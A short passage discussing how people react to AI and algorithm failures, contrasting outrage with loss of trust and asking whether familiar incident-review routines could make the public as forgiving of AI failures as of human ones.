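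This can be consistent with the finding that people are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's, because outrage and trust are different reactions. Longoni and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who saw an adviser make mistakes stopped relying on it faster if it was an algorithm than if it was a person. People may therefore blame a machine less and still be quicker to stop using it. If so, AI incidents would reduce trust more than they reduce sympathy for the company.

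Neither Malik's examples nor these experiments compare reactions to a first failure with reactions to a later one, so they don't refute the claim that people grow numb. Part of Malik's argument suggests that they might. He thinks people tolerate human error because they know its causes and have routines for explaining it, such as incident reports and reviews of what went wrong. People don't yet have that familiarity with AI failures. If AI companies develop similar routines, people may become as forgiving of AI failures as they are of stolen passwords, whether or not the failures become less dangerous.
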